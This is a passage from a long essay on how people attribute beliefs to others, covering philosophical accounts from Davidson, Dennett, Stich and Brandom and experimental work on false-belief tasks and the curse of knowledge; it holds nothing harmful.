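Attributing the false belief to the guest also gives better predictions. If he wants to talk about philosophy, he will walk over to the man with the water. An observer who credited him with the true belief would expect him to look in another room.

Grandy proposed that interpreters should instead follow a principle of humanity, attributing to a speaker a pattern of relations among beliefs, desires and the world that is as similar to their own as possible. The interpreter of the guest asks what she would have thought if she had come in through the same door and seen the same glass. She would have made the same mistake, so she attributes it to him. She needs her knowledge of what is in the glass to recognise his belief as a mistake, but she projects onto him only her way of forming beliefs from what she sees.

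Davidson has an answer to this, because his interpreter looks for agreement only as far as she can, allowing for simplicity, the effects of social conditioning and what she knows about "explicable error". Taking water for gin because it is in a martini glass is an obvious example. Grandy's case therefore refutes a rule that simply counts true beliefs, but probably not the rule Davidson proposed in 1974. The principles of charity and humanity become similar once charity allows for such errors, but humanity is the clearer guide because the interpreter can use it to work out where to expect them.

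David Lewis took a similar view in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and wants to work out Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Under Lewis's version of charity, she should interpret Karl as believing and desiring, by and large, what she thinks he ought to. This may be what she would have believed and desired herself with Karl's history of evidence and training. Lewis conceded that this standard is only the interpreter's opinion, but she has no better one to use.

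Lewis also changed the order in which the interpreter works out beliefs and meanings. Davidson's interpreter derives both together from the sentences the speaker holds true. Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from his behaviour and history, and then the meanings of his words. His method relies less on speech at the start, and it suits Quine's mouse better than Davidson's method does, since Davidson doubted that a creature without language has beliefs.

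### Dennett's rule

Daniel Dennett built a general method of prediction on the idea that a believer has the beliefs he ought to have. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) compares three ways of predicting what something will do. An observer who takes the physical stance relies on the thing's material constitution and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the design stance assumes that it will work as it was built to, for example that an alarm clock will ring at the hour it is set for. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent. She works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true.

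Dennett's working rule for beliefs is that the observer should attribute to the agent all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available. The rule is limited to relevant truths because someone sitting in a room doesn't usually know the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers, though he could easily find it out. Otherwise, the observer should assume that the agent knows quite a lot. If a man was watching while someone loaded a gun, few people will believe him when he says he didn't know it was loaded.

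A false belief needs what Dennett calls a special genealogy, a story about how the error arose, and that story consists mostly of true beliefs. A man may falsely believe something because he truly believes that Jones told him so and that Jones is clever and honest. Dennett guesses that if anyone could count beliefs, the rule about available truths would account for more than nine-tenths of a person's. He also describes a man who called a biologist from a bar to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds. When the biologist said they weren't, the man said "Damn!" and hung up. Dennett thinks one could attribute to the caller the belief that rabbits are birds, but only with some further story to explain it.

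The rule is to attribute truths, but the observer can follow it only by attributing what she takes to be true. If she wrongly thinks that the gun was loaded, she will wrongly credit the witness with knowing it. Dennett's observer therefore depends on her own picture of the world as much as Davidson's does. But she can interpret more kinds of subject, because the method doesn't require them to speak. Dennett applies it to mammals, spiders, clams and a chess computer, and more modestly to a thermostat. He also cites an electrician who described lightning in this way, saying that it always "wants" to find the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking second-best paths.

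Dennett holds that it is an objective fact that a person has a certain belief, but that only someone who uses the intentional strategy can detect it, and that the only confirmation is that the strategy predicts well. Rohin Shah, in a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), asks, with AI systems in mind, why success in the cases observed so far should carry over to new ones. jbkjr replies that one can demand a model that also works in new cases, but that building it requires further assumptions about how the system is made. An observer who interprets another person also makes such assumptions, but rarely notices them because the other person is made much as she is.

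### Irrational believers

Dennett's observer starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, so that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects that nobody is this rational, and that people describe one another's failures of reasoning all the time without difficulty.

In one of Stich's examples, an astronaut has set the controls wrongly and sent his craft into a spin. Perhaps the computer was down and he miscalculated the setting by hand. Perhaps he saw an asteroid through the window and knew its gravity was acting on the craft, but forgot to allow for it. These are ordinary explanations in terms of what he believed, but someone who may attribute only the beliefs of an ideally rational agent cannot give either, since such an agent would have drawn the right conclusion from what it knew.

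Dennett suggested that when a prediction fails, observers first suspect that the person lacked some information or wanted something else, and question his rationality only later. Stich thinks this is wrong. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich supposes that the boy isn't yet very good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him.

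Dennett can reply that the observer only starts by assuming perfect rationality, then revises downward as circumstances require, which is how *True Believers* describes the strategy. She works out the correct change, sees that the boy has given a different amount, and lowers her estimate of his arithmetic. This reply removes the contradiction but doesn't explain how she knows which way to revise. She can't learn from a theory of perfect reasoning that children make mistakes in subtraction more often than they misjudge the value of a coin. In that essay, Dennett sets irrationality aside as a source of "particularly knotty problems".

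Stich also considers whether evolution could justify the assumption of rationality, on the grounds that natural selection favours creatures with true beliefs. He answers that it favours useful beliefs. Suppose an animal becomes ill after eating one kind of berry and then avoids everything that looks similar. Most of its beliefs about what is poisonous may be false, but if other food is plentiful, the errors do it little harm and may one day save its life.

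Stich's own account of the limits of interpretation goes back to Quine. On his reading, Quine's interpreter puts herself in the believer's shoes, and she knows that this self is far from perfectly rational. He compares two employees at a factory:

- Oscar's job is to stop operations that might cause an explosion. The data in front of him logically entailed an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a danger sign. But nobody could have derived the equation until six months after the accident, when a professor at Cambridge proved the theorem needed for it.
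- Otto has to memorise a list of instructions, one of which is to order an evacuation if the red light flashes. The light flashed and he did nothing. He says that he had memorised the list, saw the light and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation.

Both men failed to draw a conclusion from what they knew. Everyone accepts Oscar's explanation, because anyone in his place would have missed the equation. Hardly anyone will accept Otto's, because observers can't imagine making his mistake. They will suspect instead that he was asleep, had never learned the list, or wanted the building to burn.

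Stich's objection succeeds against the claim that interpreters must treat people as perfectly rational. But it doesn't support the claim that they could do without projection, since his interpreter projects even more of herself than Dennett's does. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich makes projection part of what belief reports mean. To say that someone believes that p is, roughly, to say that he is in a state with the same content as the belief that would normally underlie one's own sincere utterance of "p". An observer will therefore be worst at interpreting people whose mistakes are unlike hers. She may take an unfamiliar mistake as a sign of a hidden motive, or stop attributing beliefs to the person at all.

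### Does charity hide disagreement?

An interpreter who assumes that other people are right by her own standards may fail to notice when they disagree with her. Suppose she is learning the language of a village where people accept a certain sentence whenever someone falls ill after a quarrel. It might mean "He is sick with worry" or "Someone has bewitched him". She believes that worry can make people ill but doesn't believe in witchcraft, so by her standards the first translation makes the villagers right more often. If they do believe in witchcraft, choosing that translation replaces their belief with one of hers.

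Davidson replies that the purpose of the method is to make "meaningful disagreement possible". The interpreter can't raise the question of witchcraft until she has identified the villagers' words for people, illness and quarrels, and she does this by assuming that they are mostly right about who is ill and who has quarrelled. Against that background she can recognise one strange belief. If the villagers then look for the person responsible and demand that this person lift the spell, "sick with worry" becomes a poor translation. The principle of humanity also helps, since the interpreter can ask what she would believe if everyone she trusted had taught her about witches from childhood.

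This answer is good where the disagreement is limited, but less reassuring where it extends to most of what the other party thinks. Davidson accepts that an interpreter could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts or beliefs were radically different from her own. He considers an attempt to get around this with a chain of translations, in which English speakers can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how the English speakers would know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. The Saturnian might tell them so, but they would then have reason to wonder whether they had understood what he said.

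The reply shows that they could not establish that Plutonian was a language they couldn't translate. It doesn't obviously show that no such language could exist. Davidson thinks the idea of such a language has no clear sense, because he thinks nobody understands what it is for a sentence to be true apart from being able to translate it. Someone who rejects this premise can accept his account of how interpretation has to begin and still think that we may be unable to interpret some believers. Davidson doesn't conclude that everyone shares one conceptual scheme, because he thinks that if it makes no sense to say people's schemes differ, it makes no sense to say they are the same.

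He also allows that when others think differently from us, no general principle or evidence can force us to decide that the difference lies in their beliefs rather than their concepts. A man who keeps calling ketches "yawls" may mean something different by the word, or he may have unusual beliefs about boats. More questions will sometimes settle which it is, but in other cases both descriptions will work equally well.

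### When the believer knows more

In most of these cases the interpreter knows at least as much as the believer, including what is in the martini glass and how much change the boy should have given. Abram Demski's post *Vingean Agency* considers the opposite case. Bob thinks that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more, and that she pursues her goals effectively. Demski calls agency viewed this way "Vingean", after the writer Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict agents smarter than oneself. Bob can't predict Alice's exact moves, but he expects them to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he could think of.

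Demski argues that Bob has little use for a separate list of Alice's beliefs. Suppose Bob knows that Alice wants cheese, and he thinks she knows better than he does where it is. When she turns left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left, without first reasoning that she thinks so.

Before Alice moves, the observer's best estimate of her belief is his own belief. Suppose he assigns a probability of 0.6 to the cheese being on the left, and thinks that Alice has already looked. Then he assigns a probability of 0.6 to her being certain that it is there, and 0.4 to her being certain that it isn't. His expectation of the probability she assigns is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, the same as his own. He doesn't know which of the two she believes, but tracking her beliefs separately won't help him find out.

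A commenter on the post objects that Bob may know what Alice believes without being able to use it. Suppose Alice has just invented general relativity and Bob is a mediocre physicist. He knows she believes time and space are relative, but has no idea what this means. The commenter thinks Bob should keep using Newtonian physics for physical predictions, even where it contradicts what Alice believes. Demski replies that Bob can also believe, on Alice's authority, that time and space are relative. Another commenter adds that Bob can then treat Newtonian physics as an approximation and try to estimate its error.

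Demski's reply works for prediction, but "believe" is a strong word for Bob's state. In Davidson's terms, Bob holds Alice's sentence true without knowing what belief she expresses by it. He can give a correct de dicto report by repeating her words, but he couldn't explain it. Demski notices the problem and says he knows of no Bayesian way to distinguish believing something from believing that a sentence one doesn't understand is true.

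Demski himself then suggests a harder case. Whenever Alice says that something is relative, she starts writing unfamiliar mathematics on a whiteboard, which Bob can't divide into equations. He may learn that the letter beta tends to appear, but he has to learn this by watching her, because he can't work it out by asking what he would do in her place. Demski is unsure what to conclude. It seems reasonable to say that Bob can use his own beliefs to predict what Alice will achieve, but will need separate observations of her to predict the steps he doesn't understand.

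Even a very intelligent Alice may lack evidence that Bob has, and another commenter points out that her beliefs can then differ predictably from his. Suppose Bob moved the cheese from the left to the right while Alice was out of the room. She may be clever enough to work this out from a clue he overlooked, but he shouldn't count on it. If he uses his own belief that the cheese is on the right to predict what she will do, he will probably be wrong. He should expect her to turn left, and when she does, he shouldn't conclude that there is cheese there.

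## Do people in fact take their own beliefs as the starting point?

Psychologists have been giving people problems like Bob's with the cheese since 1983, when Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first false-belief task. In such a task, participants have to predict the actions of someone who is wrong about a fact the participants know. In the best-known version, a child watches Sally put a ball in a box and leave. Anne then moves the ball to a basket, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look for it when she comes back.

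Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein (2016) explain in *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* that five-year-olds tend to say, correctly, that Sally will look in the box, while three-year-olds tend to say she will look in the basket. The three-year-olds aren't guessing, because guesses would be spread over both places, and their answers favour the place where they know the ball is. In another version, a child sees a crayon box, guesses that it contains crayons, and finds balloons inside. Young children then claim that they had guessed balloons all along. They also expect other people, sometimes even a baby, to know about the balloons.

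These mistakes look like projection. But Davidson and the other philosophers claimed that all interpreters must project, and adults almost always pass the simple version of the task. To find out whether adults also start from their own beliefs, psychologists needed harder tasks and some idea of what goes on in an observer's mind.

### Mechanisms that would produce projection

According to simulation theory, people predict others by using their own minds as a model. Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman have defended different versions of it. In Goldman's version, an observer pretends to have Sally's beliefs and desires, makes a decision based on them, and attributes that decision to Sally. The observer has to keep what she knows about the basket out of the pretence, and if she doesn't fully do so, her prediction will shift towards the basket. The method relies on the two minds working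 alike, so one might also expect people to use it less for a believer who is very different from them.

Alan Leslie and his colleagues propose that one process generates beliefs Sally might have and another selects among them. The observer's own belief is always a candidate, and the second process selects it unless something inhibits it. This is a sensible default, since most everyday beliefs are true. On this account, a three-year-old fails because she can't yet inhibit the answer "basket". She should do better if she doesn't know where the ball is, because then she has no answer of her own to inhibit.

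Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich propose that an observer attributes her own beliefs to everyone by default and corrects them when she learns of a difference, for example that Sally was out of the room. She doesn't have to pretend to be Sally to do this. Nicholas Epley and his colleagues similarly propose that the observer starts from her own view and moves away from it in steps. If she stops too early, her answer will lie somewhere between her own view and Sally's. If people attribute their own beliefs by default, the worst errors should occur where nothing draws their attention to a difference.

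Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, object that Leslie's theory doesn't explain where the candidate beliefs come from or how the second process selects which ones to inhibit. They think simulation leaves a similar gap, because the observer must first decide which of her own beliefs are relevant. Quine raised the same difficulty when he asked whether to imagine Caesar with his own weapons or with modern ones. Still, each of these theories implies that knowing where the ball is should make an observer worse at predicting what Sally will do, and this can be tested in adults.

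### The curse of knowledge in adults

The curse of knowledge is the tendency to overestimate how much others share our knowledge. In an early experiment, which Ghrear and colleagues describe in their 2016 review, participants read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who learned that it had ended in a stalemate thought that people who hadn't been told the outcome would be more likely to predict one. The bias persists even when participants are warned about it or paid to avoid it.

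Susan Birch and Paul Bloom (2007) looked for the same effect in a false-belief task. In their story, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin and rearranges the four containers, so that the red one is now where the blue one was. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. One group read that the violin was now in the red container, another that it was in the purple one, and a third only that it was in "another container".

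The group who knew that the violin was in the red container gave Vicki a 34% chance of looking there first, compared with 23% in the group who didn't know where it was. They also gave her a lower chance of looking in the blue container (59% against 71%). Knowing that the violin was in the purple container had no clear effect. Birch and Bloom concluded that adults' knowledge biases their predictions when the believer might plausibly act in line with it. Vicki might plausibly go to the red container because it stands where she left her violin.

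Birch and Bloom's groups had only about 50 people each. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) originally wanted to use the task to measure how well individual adults reason about other minds. In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* they report seven experiments with 3,074 participants in all. Some of the experiments used Birch and Bloom's exact materials. They compare the results using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Birch and Bloom's result corresponds to a *d* of 0.47, and the seven experiments together gave 0.20.

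If the ratings followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.47 would mean that in about 63 of every 100 random pairings, someone who knew where the violin was rated the red container higher than someone who didn't. A *d* of 0.20 would mean about 56 of every 100, and no effect would mean 50. Across the seven experiments, weighted by the number of participants, the average rating was about 26% for those who knew and 21% for those who didn't.

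Some details make it doubtful that even this small difference measures only projection. In the pooled data, knowing that the violin was in the red container did not reliably lower the ratings for the blue one, where Vicki thinks it is. In the second experiment, an extra group read that Denise had rearranged the containers, but nothing about her moving the violin. This group gave the red container 29%, not reliably different from the 33% given by people who knew the violin was in it. People who knew it was in the purple container gave the red one 31%. So in that experiment, knowing that the violin was in the red container can't explain that container's higher ratings.

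Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt conclude that the bias may matter little in everyday life. Even in Birch and Bloom's data, people who knew where the violin was thought Vicki was much more likely to look in the blue container than in the red one, so if they had been forced to choose one, few would have made the wrong prediction.

### People, strangers and dogs

Farrar and Ostojić (2018) suspected that the seven experiments had found a small effect because many participants did not see Vicki as someone like themselves. In most of the experiments, Vicki was East Asian with an English name, and the participants were ethnically diverse. In *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* they ran three experiments with white participants from Britain and the United States. The believer was a white Western European, a West African or a dog, and the hidden object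 was a ball.

In the first experiment, participants who knew where the ball was expected the dog to look there more often than participants who didn't. But they may have assumed the dog could smell it. For the second experiment, the researchers therefore put the containers inside a house, behind four windows, and asked which window the person would tap or the dog would scratch from outside. The third repeated the second with many more people. The table gives the size of the bias in each case, as Cohen's *d*.

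| Believer | Experiment 1 (283 people) | Experiment 2 (281 people) | Experiment 3 (744 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Western European | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| West African | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.39 |
| Dog | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The third experiment, much larger than the second, found a similar bias for all three believers, although the second had given some evidence that people project only onto those who resemble them. Participants who knew where the ball was gave its container a probability of 40% on average, against 29% for those who didn't. Over all three experiments, the bias for human believers was 0.39, about twice Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt's figure and a little below Birch and Bloom's.

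It isn't quite settled whether the bias depends on how much the believer resembles the participant. An earlier study by Andrew Todd and his colleagues found that German participants showed the bias for a German believer but not for a Turkish one. When Farrar and Ostojić added those data to their own, the difference in bias between believers from the participants' own group and those from other groups became statistically significant. They suggest that particular relations between groups may matter more than dissimilarity itself.

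The result for the dog is hard to explain if people simulate only minds like their own. A defender of simulation can reply that people also simulate dogs, as Quine's observer simulated the mouse, but do it badly.

### Is the bias about other minds at all?

An observer might also misjudge Sally's belief because a new fact interferes with an old one in the observer's own memory. Researchers can check this with the Sandbox Task. Participants read that Tom buries a spare key in the garden and goes indoors. While he is inside, Rachel digs it up and hides it elsewhere in the garden. After a 20-second word puzzle, participants click on a long strip that represents the garden. Because they can click anywhere on it, the experimenter can measure how far each answer shifts from the first hiding place towards the second.

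In *The unreliability of egocentric bias across self–other and memory–belief distinctions* (Samuel, Legg and colleagues, 2018), 153 adults did the task. Everyone answered some questions about where they themselves remembered Tom burying the key. One group also said where Tom remembered burying it, another where he believed it to be, and another where he would look. The correct answer was always the first hiding place.

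Participants' answers shifted towards the second hiding place on every kind of question, but about as far when they reported their own memories as when they reported Tom's belief (a median of 2.4% of the strip's length for both). The researchers found no reliable difference between questions about oneself and questions about Tom. For the question of where Tom would look, the data were 11 times more likely if there was no extra bias than if there was. For the question about his belief, they were only 1.2 times more likely, which is close to no evidence either way.

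Several earlier experiments with this task, including one by the same group, had found more drift for beliefs than for memories. In a follow-up, that group also asked participants where a film of the first burial would show the object. Their answers drifted as much on that question as on questions about beliefs. A film has no mind to project onto, so some of what looks like projection may be a general difficulty in keeping an out-of-date version of the facts separate from the current one.

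### Why three-year-olds fail

The theories differ most clearly in what they predict about children. If three-year-olds don't understand that a belief can be false, they should fail the task whether or not they know where the ball is. If their own knowledge misleads them, they should do better when they don't know. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021) tested these predictions in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* with 230 children aged three to six.

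Each child heard four stories, acted out with stick figures and four coloured containers. In two, the experimenter told the child where the second character had hidden the object, and in the other two she said that nobody knew. Three-year-olds who knew where the object was had an estimated 26% chance of answering correctly, about what they would get by guessing among four containers. Their chance was 58% when they didn't know. Older children had a 50 to 60% chance whether or not they knew. When children who knew the object's location answered wrongly, they chose that location 80% of the time.

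This effect is far larger than any of those in adults, and Leslie's theory predicts it. But a child can pass without attributing a belief. If she doesn't know where Bill's chocolate is now, she may name the container where he put it simply because it is the only place she connects with the chocolate. An earlier study that also kept the location from children found the task hard even for four-year-olds, although its procedure was rather different. So the experiment is convincing evidence that knowing the location misleads young children, but less convincing evidence that they understand false beliefs.

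In another experiment, children aged three to five met a puppet called Percy, who had seen inside some toys and not others. Children who had seen inside the toys themselves overestimated how much Percy knew, but children who had not seen inside didn't underestimate it. Ghrear and colleagues argue in the 2016 review that plain egocentrism can't explain this, because an egocentric child should project ignorance as well as knowledge. Default attribution explains the results better, because a child who doesn't know what is in a toy has no belief about it to attribute to Percy.

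Ghrear and colleagues prefer another explanation. When a fact is easy to process, because it is familiar or fits with what one already knows, people may mistake this ease for a sign that the fact is obvious to everyone. In support, they cite experiments in which children overestimated how many of their peers knew the answer to a question, but only when the answer was familiar. They also cite Birch and Bloom's finding that adults showed the bias only when the violin was in a plausible place. This second finding is weaker support than it looks, because Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt found that plausibility had only about a third of the effect reported in the original study.

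### Crediting people with facts they couldn't know

In a false-belief task, the story makes it plain that Sally has missed something. People may project more when nobody points this out. Bio and Khemlani, in *Naïve epistemics*, which the journal *Cognition* accepted in September 2025, gave adults puzzles about a scavenger hunt. One of them runs roughly as follows:

1. Taylor is in the study, and the library is locked.
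2. Taylor knows that if there is a globe in the library, the password is "pear".
3. There is a globe in the library.
4. What, if anything, follows?

It follows that the password is "pear", but not that Taylor knows this, since she can't see into the library. Participants built their answers by clicking on words and phrases. In the first experiment, 43 of 54 people credited someone at least once with a conclusion that the puzzle gave no grounds for attributing. They made this "omniscience error" on 33% of trials where the person couldn't get into the room. The figure was 54% where the person was in the room with the object, although participants could reasonably assume in those trials that the person had seen it.

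These percentages probably overstate the tendency. The puzzles are about Taylor, and "Taylor" and "knows" were among the words on offer, so some participants may have thought the question was about her. Bio and Khemlani calculate that random clicking would almost never produce a given sentence, but participants could still have misunderstood the question. Later versions provide better evidence. They stated that the participant knew about the object and the other person did not, and people still made the error.

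Bio and Khemlani think that people reason by building a small mental model of a situation and labelling it with the name of whoever knows or believes it. Here, a reader ought to keep one model of what Taylor knows and another of the facts, but it takes less effort to add the globe to the model already labelled "Taylor". Their explanation isn't quite projection, because a reader who does this credits Taylor with a fact that the reader knows without assuming that the two of them think alike.

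### Knowledge before belief

All these experiments rest on the assumption that an observer's basic task is to work out what someone believes. In *Knowledge before Belief*, Jonathan Phillips, Wesley Buckwalter and colleagues (2021) argue that tracking what others know is more basic. They point out that children talk about knowledge before they talk about belief, and that apes and monkeys seem to recognise when another animal knows where food is. The evidence that apes and monkeys understand false beliefs is much weaker.

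On this view, an observer first registers that Sally doesn't know where the ball is. Working out what Sally thinks instead is a further step, which the observer may not take unless she needs to. Like Dennett's observer, she still relies on her own picture of the world, but she can begin with what Sally has seen rather than by giving Sally all her own beliefs and then taking some away.

Bio and Khemlani also think that knowledge is easier to reason about than belief. If Ari *knows* that a meeting is on Wednesday or Thursday, one can ignore the other days. If he only *believes* it, the meeting could be on any day. Their participants made slightly fewer omniscience errors when the puzzle used "knows" than when it used "believes" (41% versus 47%), which fits this view. But the children who overestimated Percy's knowledge show that the curse of knowledge affects judgements about what others know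 as well as what they believe, so tracking knowledge first would not protect an observer from it.

### Do other people's beliefs intrude on one's own?

If people registered others' beliefs automatically, they would have less need to start from their own. Ágnes Kovács, Ernő Téglás and Ansgar Endress (2010) reported evidence that adults do. Participants watched films in which a ball rolled behind a screen and sometimes out again, while a cartoon character watched part of what happened. The screen then dropped, and participants pressed a key if they saw the ball. They seemed to respond faster when the character believed the ball was behind the screen, although the character's belief was irrelevant to the task.

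Phillips, Ong and colleagues, in *A second look at automatic theory of mind*, obtained the same central effects but traced them to the timing of an attention check. Participants had to press a different key when the character left the scene, which happened at different moments in different films. In eight studies, the researchers separated the timing of this key press from the character's beliefs. The effect appeared when only the timing varied and disappeared when only the beliefs varied. Phillips and colleagues conclude only that this experiment gives no reason to think that adults register others' beliefs automatically. They don't claim to have shown that adults never do.

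The evidence from infants is also mixed. A well-known study found that 15-month-olds looked longer, as if surprised, when someone searched for an object in a place where she could not have known it was. According to Ghrear and colleagues, several laboratories have since failed to replicate such findings.

### Starting point or contamination?

Knowing a fact that a believer has plainly missed shifts adults' predictions by about five to ten percentage points, an effect size of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. We can't tell from the final ratings whether people started from their own view and nearly always corrected it, or started from what Vicki saw and then let their own knowledge distort the answer slightly. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt cite studies of conversation in which listeners used what they knew about the speaker's beliefs almost at once, though their own knowledge also had a detectable influence.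 This counts somewhat against a process that always begins with the self and corrects afterwards. So does the Sandbox Task, where people were about as biased about their own memories as about another person's beliefs.

But these experiments measure what happens to a single fact, which the experimenter deliberately hides from the believer. In Wimmer and Perner's original story, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one. Apperly and colleagues observe that Maxi could reasonably expect to find it in the green cupboard if he knows his mother prefers to keep food there. He might even believe that it is in the blue cupboard every day except Thursdays. Hardly anyone considers such possibilities. Observers take it for granted that Maxi shares their assumptions about cupboards, mothers and chocolate, and they couldn't predict where he will look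 without these assumptions. The usual tasks can't measure these shared assumptions, because the experimenter makes them too. The curse of knowledge is a small effect by comparison.

Apperly and colleagues think that observers get these assumptions from years of conversation, not by looking into themselves. On their view, people learn which attributions others would accept as plausible, and rely on this even when they are alone. Two people can then interpret each other without being alike, as long as they have learned to expect the same things.

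Their best evidence comes from a 2025 study by some of the same researchers. Young adults from varied backgrounds helped write nine stories about social situations, and each author decided which interpretation was right. When 2,612 adolescents and adults interpreted the stories, they did better on those by authors who resembled them. Projection would explain this, since one's own reaction is a better guide to someone similar. But similar people have often learned the same expectations, so the theory of Apperly and colleagues explains it equally well. The participants who scored highest were the least affected by resemblance, which suggests that good interpreters can set aside their own reactions when they need to.

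Separating the two explanations requires observers whose own beliefs differ from what most people around them think. An astronomer knows that summer isn't caused by the earth being closer to the sun, and she may also know that many people think it is. Suppose someone asks her what a stranger thinks causes summer. If she starts from her own beliefs, she should think of the correct explanation first and then have to adjust for the stranger's likely view. If she starts from what people generally think, she should think of the common mistake immediately. The experiments on Vicki's violin don't distinguish between these possibilities, because they gave participants a private fact but no reason to think that other people had a different opinion about it.

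## Whose words and categories does a belief report use?

Suppose the astronomer guesses correctly that the stranger, who lives in the northern hemisphere, thinks summer comes when the earth is closest to the sun. She still has to choose words for his belief. If she says "He thinks summer comes when the earth is closest to the sun", he will agree. But she knows that the earth is closest to the sun in early January, so she could also say "He thinks the position the earth reaches in early January brings us summer." He would reject this second report, although it describes the same belief. Listeners can tell from it that he is wrong, but only because the astronomer has added a fact he doesn't know.

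### Two commitments in one sentence

The American philosopher Robert Brandom explains such reports in chapter 8 of *Making It Explicit* (1994) by asking who has to answer for which claims. On his view, anyone who asserts something undertakes a commitment, and must be ready to give reasons for the claim and accept what follows from it. Each person in a conversation keeps track of the others' commitments from his or her own point of view, much as players keep score in a game. A speaker attributes a commitment by entering it on someone else's side of the score, and undertakes one by entering it on her own.

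Someone who reports a belief attributes one commitment and takes on another. A speaker who says "Ralph believes that there are spies" attributes to Ralph a commitment to there being spies, and commits herself to the claim that Ralph has this belief. If challenged, she has to produce evidence about Ralph, but she doesn't have to defend the claim that there are spies.

For Brandom, the difference between de dicto and de re lies in who answers for the words inside the report. In a de dicto report, the attributor describes Ralph's commitment only in words that she thinks he would accept. In a de re report, she puts in the subject position a description for which she takes responsibility herself. The report about Ortcutt works like this:

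1. Ralph would accept "The man in the brown hat is a spy."
2. The attributor accepts that the man in the brown hat is Ortcutt.
3. She reports that Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy.

Quine called this step exportation. In Brandom's view, it involves only one belief of Ralph's, which the attributor has described using an identity that she accepts and he may not.

In Brandom's main example, a defence lawyer has called a witness whom the prosecutor considers a pathological liar. The prosecutor tells the court, "The defence lawyer believes a pathological liar is a trustworthy witness." The defence lawyer objects that he doesn't believe that; he believes that the man who has just testified is trustworthy. The prosecutor replies that this is what she meant, since she has shown that the man who has just testified is a pathological liar.

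Both lawyers accept that the defence lawyer trusts the man who has just testified. They disagree about whether that man is a liar, and the prosecutor put her own view of him into her report of the defence lawyer's belief. If she had said "He believes *of* a pathological liar that he is a trustworthy witness", the jury would have known that "pathological liar" was her description. English speakers usually leave out the "of", so a juror might think the defence lawyer believes that pathological liars make trustworthy witnesses.

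The prosecutor's wording has a legitimate use because it lets her assess the lawyer's belief. She accepts that pathological liars aren't trustworthy, so once she has described the witness as one, she can conclude that the lawyer's belief is false. In another of Brandom's examples, a healer believes that drinking a liquor made from a certain tree's bark prevents malaria. An outsider who can only repeat the healer's words may have no idea whether to believe him. But if she finds out that the liquor contains quinine, she can report that he believes *of quinine* that it prevents malaria, and compare this with what she knows about quinine. She may also learn something from him. Brandom thinks that this is what it means to treat a belief as about something in the world, and not merely as a sentence that someone would accept.

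As with Ralph, though, a de re report doesn't explain very well why someone acts as he does. Calling the witness looks mad if we say "He believes of a pathological liar that he is trustworthy", but sensible if we give the de dicto report. The de re report better explains what happens next, such as why the case collapses when the prosecutor reads out the witness's earlier statements.

### Stich and the word "that"

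Brandom's attributor can in principle keep her own commitments out of a de dicto report. Stich's rival account involves her in every report, because she uses herself as the standard of comparison. He begins with Davidson's treatment of the word "that", on which "Galileo said that the earth moves" contains two utterances, roughly "Galileo said that" and "The earth moves". "That" points to the second utterance, as it points to a gesture when someone says "When the teacher's back was turned, the boy went like *that*." The whole sentence is true if Galileo said the same thing as the speaker says with the second utterance.

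Davidson's treatment explains opacity simply. If the speaker swaps "Superman" for "Clark Kent" in the second utterance, "that" points to a different utterance, so the truth of the whole may change. Stich values the treatment for another reason. In *A Content Theory of Belief* he imagines that he sees his acquaintance Charlie pacing outside a bank and explains, "He believes his girl friend has gone to the bank." Those words could be about any number of women, and "bank" could mean a riverbank. But nobody who hears them on that street will misunderstand, because "that" points to a particular utterance made in a particular place.

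Stich combines this with Quine's idea that the reporter is putting on a small performance. On his account, "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury" means roughly:

> Lead floats on mercury. Andrea is in a belief state similar to the one that would have led me to say that, if I had said it in the usual sincere way.

The speaker performs the first sentence without asserting it. The second sentence needs the words "would have" because people attribute beliefs that nobody has ever sincerely expressed, such as the belief that Buckingham Palace is full of pickles.

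### Mrs. T

Stich says "similar" and not "the same" because of cases like Mrs. T's. She worked for his family when he was a child, and he gives a slightly idealised description of her in an earlier chapter, *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*. As a young woman she was shocked by the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901, and in her sixties she still talked about it and its effects on politics. In her seventies she gradually lost her memory, although her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. Some weeks before her death, she could still answer that McKinley was assassinated when asked what had happened to him, but she didn't know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or what dying was.

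Almost everyone Stich asked said that by then Mrs. T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. Yet nobody can name the day on which she stopped. It seems better to say that her belief became less and less like the one that other people express with those words, as her other beliefs disappeared from around it. Stich concludes that an attributor compares the believer's state with one of her own, and that three kinds of similarity matter most:

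- **Causal pattern.** Two beliefs are similar if they arise from the same perceptions, combine with other beliefs in the same ways and lead to the same actions.
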